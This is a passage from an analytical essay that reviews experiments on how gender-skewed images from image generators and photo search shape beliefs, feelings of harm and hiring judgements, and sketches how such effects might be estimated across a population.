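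These effects look many times larger than the one in familiar jobs, but participants answered different questions. On a forced choice, someone whose estimate of women's share rises from 49 to 51 per cent would switch from "man" to "woman" despite barely changing their mind. The experiments are good evidence that pictures can create a belief where there was none, but a poor basis for predicting how one more picture of a male engineer affects an adult who already has a view of engineering.

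In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found that gender bias is more prevalent in online images than in text and has a stronger psychological effect. This supports concern about pictures as a medium, but a comparison with text does not show what effect changing the gender split within a set of pictures would have.

In 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. The choice involved race as well as gender, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gender imbalance in the pictures.

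Alvero and colleagues tested whether generated faces change how people treat real ones by asking 570 American adults to judge applicants for a customer-service job. Every participant judged the same twelve real candidates, and some also saw eight profiles with generated faces mixed in. Those who saw generated faces advanced 72.5 per cent of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4 per cent among participants who saw only unmodified real faces. They also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability (the comparison group's average was 5.26) and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

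The experiment shows that generated pictures can affect decisions about people who are not in them. It does not show that a surplus of men has this effect, because the team varied the faces but not the share of men. The team also selected the generated faces for attractiveness. These averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the real faces, so ordinary output might have a weaker effect or none.

### Feeling harmed without changing one's mind

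Wang and colleagues measured changes in beliefs, attitudes and behaviour separately from whether people felt harmed, and the results differed. They used mistakes in photo search, such as a search for "oven" that returns photos of women with no oven in them. The mistakes either fitted a stereotype, went against one, or had nothing to do with stereotypes.

Wang and colleagues divided 600 people into three groups and showed each group a different kind of mistake. Participants then answered questions about men and women and wrote tags and captions for photographs. After correction for multiple tests, the groups did not differ significantly. If they were of equal size, an uncorrected test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the effects of such mistakes are too diffuse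 and slow to appear in a single survey.

Effects on feelings were easier to detect. When 100 people rated how personally harmful they found the mistakes, from 0 to 9, women rated the stereotypical ones 1.06 points higher than the neutral ones. For men the difference was 0.18 points, which could be chance. A second study asked 300 people about feelings such as distress and shame, and found differences of 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Asking people directly how harmful something is may encourage them to find harm in it, but that alone would not explain why the difference was larger for women.

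In the second study, men reported 0.34 points more distress at mistakes that went against stereotypes than at mistakes that fitted them, while women showed the opposite pattern. The reaction against stereotype-breaking mistakes was strongest for things people wear, such as lipstick on a man. A harm score that added up these feelings would penalise a generator for drawing a man in lipstick. Wang and colleagues argue for giving such reactions less weight if they come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. That is defensible, but it makes even a score built from viewers' own reports depend on a moral judgement about whose distress should count.

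### From one page of pictures to a population

An estimate of the effect on a whole population would need a calculation like this one:

expected effect = exposure × skew × effect per exposure × persistence.

Exposure is the number of times people see such pictures, and persistence is the fraction of the effect that remains at a later date. Skew here means the difference between the share of men in the pictures people see and the share in the pictures they would otherwise have seen, not the distance from an equal split.

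| Term | What it means for engineers | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many people see generated pictures of engineers, and how often | None from these experiments or from the audits |
| Skew | The surplus of men in the pictures people see | Plentiful for audit prompts, but not for pictures in circulation |
| Effect per exposure | The change in a belief or choice for each point of skew | A few experiments, mostly with image search |
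| Persistence | The fraction left after a week or a year | Very little. Kay and colleagues, Vlasceanu and Amodio and Alvero and colleagues measured their effects in the same session |

The two-week gap in the experiment by Kay and colleagues came before the pictures, so it says nothing about persistence.

The coefficient of 0.070 gives a rough idea of how much a single viewing changes one person's estimate. Compared with an equal split, a set of pictures with 96 per cent men has a skew of 46 points, which would change the viewer's estimate by 3.2 points. Compared with the American workforce, the skew is 12 points and the change would be 0.8. If an illustrator would otherwise have used stock photographs with 90 per cent men, the generator would add only 6 points of skew and change the estimate by 0.4. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that a handful of generated pictures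 has the same effect as a full page of search results.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the effect remained after a month. The largest of the three changes, 3.2 points, would shrink to about 0.3 points. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the immediate change, and about 60,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting what was left a month later. Asking for estimates beforehand, as Kay and colleagues did, would reduce these numbers, but the need for such large samples helps to explain why data on persistence are scarce.

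A small effect can still matter. Chien and Danks note that a tiny change in each person's likelihood of applying for a job can add up to a significant change for a group. If skewed pictures made each of a million girls 0.1 percentage points less likely to study engineering, there would be 1,000 fewer engineering students. But none of the experiments measured career choices, and it is not known how many people would decide against becoming engineers because of a given error about women's share of engineers.

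Audits may also misjudge the skew that reaches the public, because people choose among the pictures they generate. In a study by Kay and colleagues, participants picking an image for a business presentation tended to choose one that matched the occupation's majority gender. The pictures that users of image generators publish will be more skewed than those in an audit if users choose the same way, and less skewed if they take care to include women.

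Multiplying the terms also assumes that the hundredth image of a male engineer has as much effect as the first. The effects of repeated images might add up, as Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest, or people might stop noticing the images. For some outcomes, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, attractive generated faces lowered people's opinion of the real candidates shown alongside them, so images do not always shift judgements of real people towards what they show.

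Not every change in belief is a harm. Someone who estimates that 30 per cent of American engineers are women, and lowers the estimate to 27 per cent after seeing skewed pictures, has moved closer to the true figure of 16 per cent. Chien and Danks argue that an unfavourable association can be acceptable as a description of the world and even useful for making policy. Whether the more accurate belief does harm depends on what the person does with it. A manager might use it to justify ignoring women applicants, or to argue for recruiting more of them.

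### Harms outside the calculation

A calculation based on beliefs would leave out the harm that women felt from stereotypical photo-search mistakes. It would also leave out the loss of belonging that, according to Wang and colleagues, earlier research on gender-biased image search had found. Researchers could calculate these outcomes separately, but to add them to changes in belief, they would have to decide, for example, how many points of distress equal one point of error about the workforce. No experiment can settle that, because it is a judgement about how much each outcome matters.

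The calculation also omits harm to the person using the generator, which can occur even if nobody else sees the pictures. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image followed only about half of the requests for the opposite of a strong default. A woman who wants a picture of someone like herself at work may have to ask several times or give up.

Katzman and colleagues would consider the effect on women's standing as a group the most important omission. They do not treat standing as a sum of individual changes in belief, so better data on exposure or persistence would not capture it. They need an argument that a particular portrayal supports a hierarchy. Such an argument can establish that a picture demeans women, or that one portrayal is worse than another, but it does not provide a number with which to weight a headcount.

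Finally, the calculation covers only the effect of pictures on people, but people also make the pictures that train generators. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that Google image results for "person" showed a higher share of men in countries with more gender inequality, first in 37 countries and then in 52. Together with their experiments, this suggests a loop in which unequal societies produce skewed pictures, which then encourage unequal choices. They tested each effect separately, so the strength of the loop is unknown. If it is strong, small effects could compound as new generators are trained, and a calculation for a single round would underestimate the harm.
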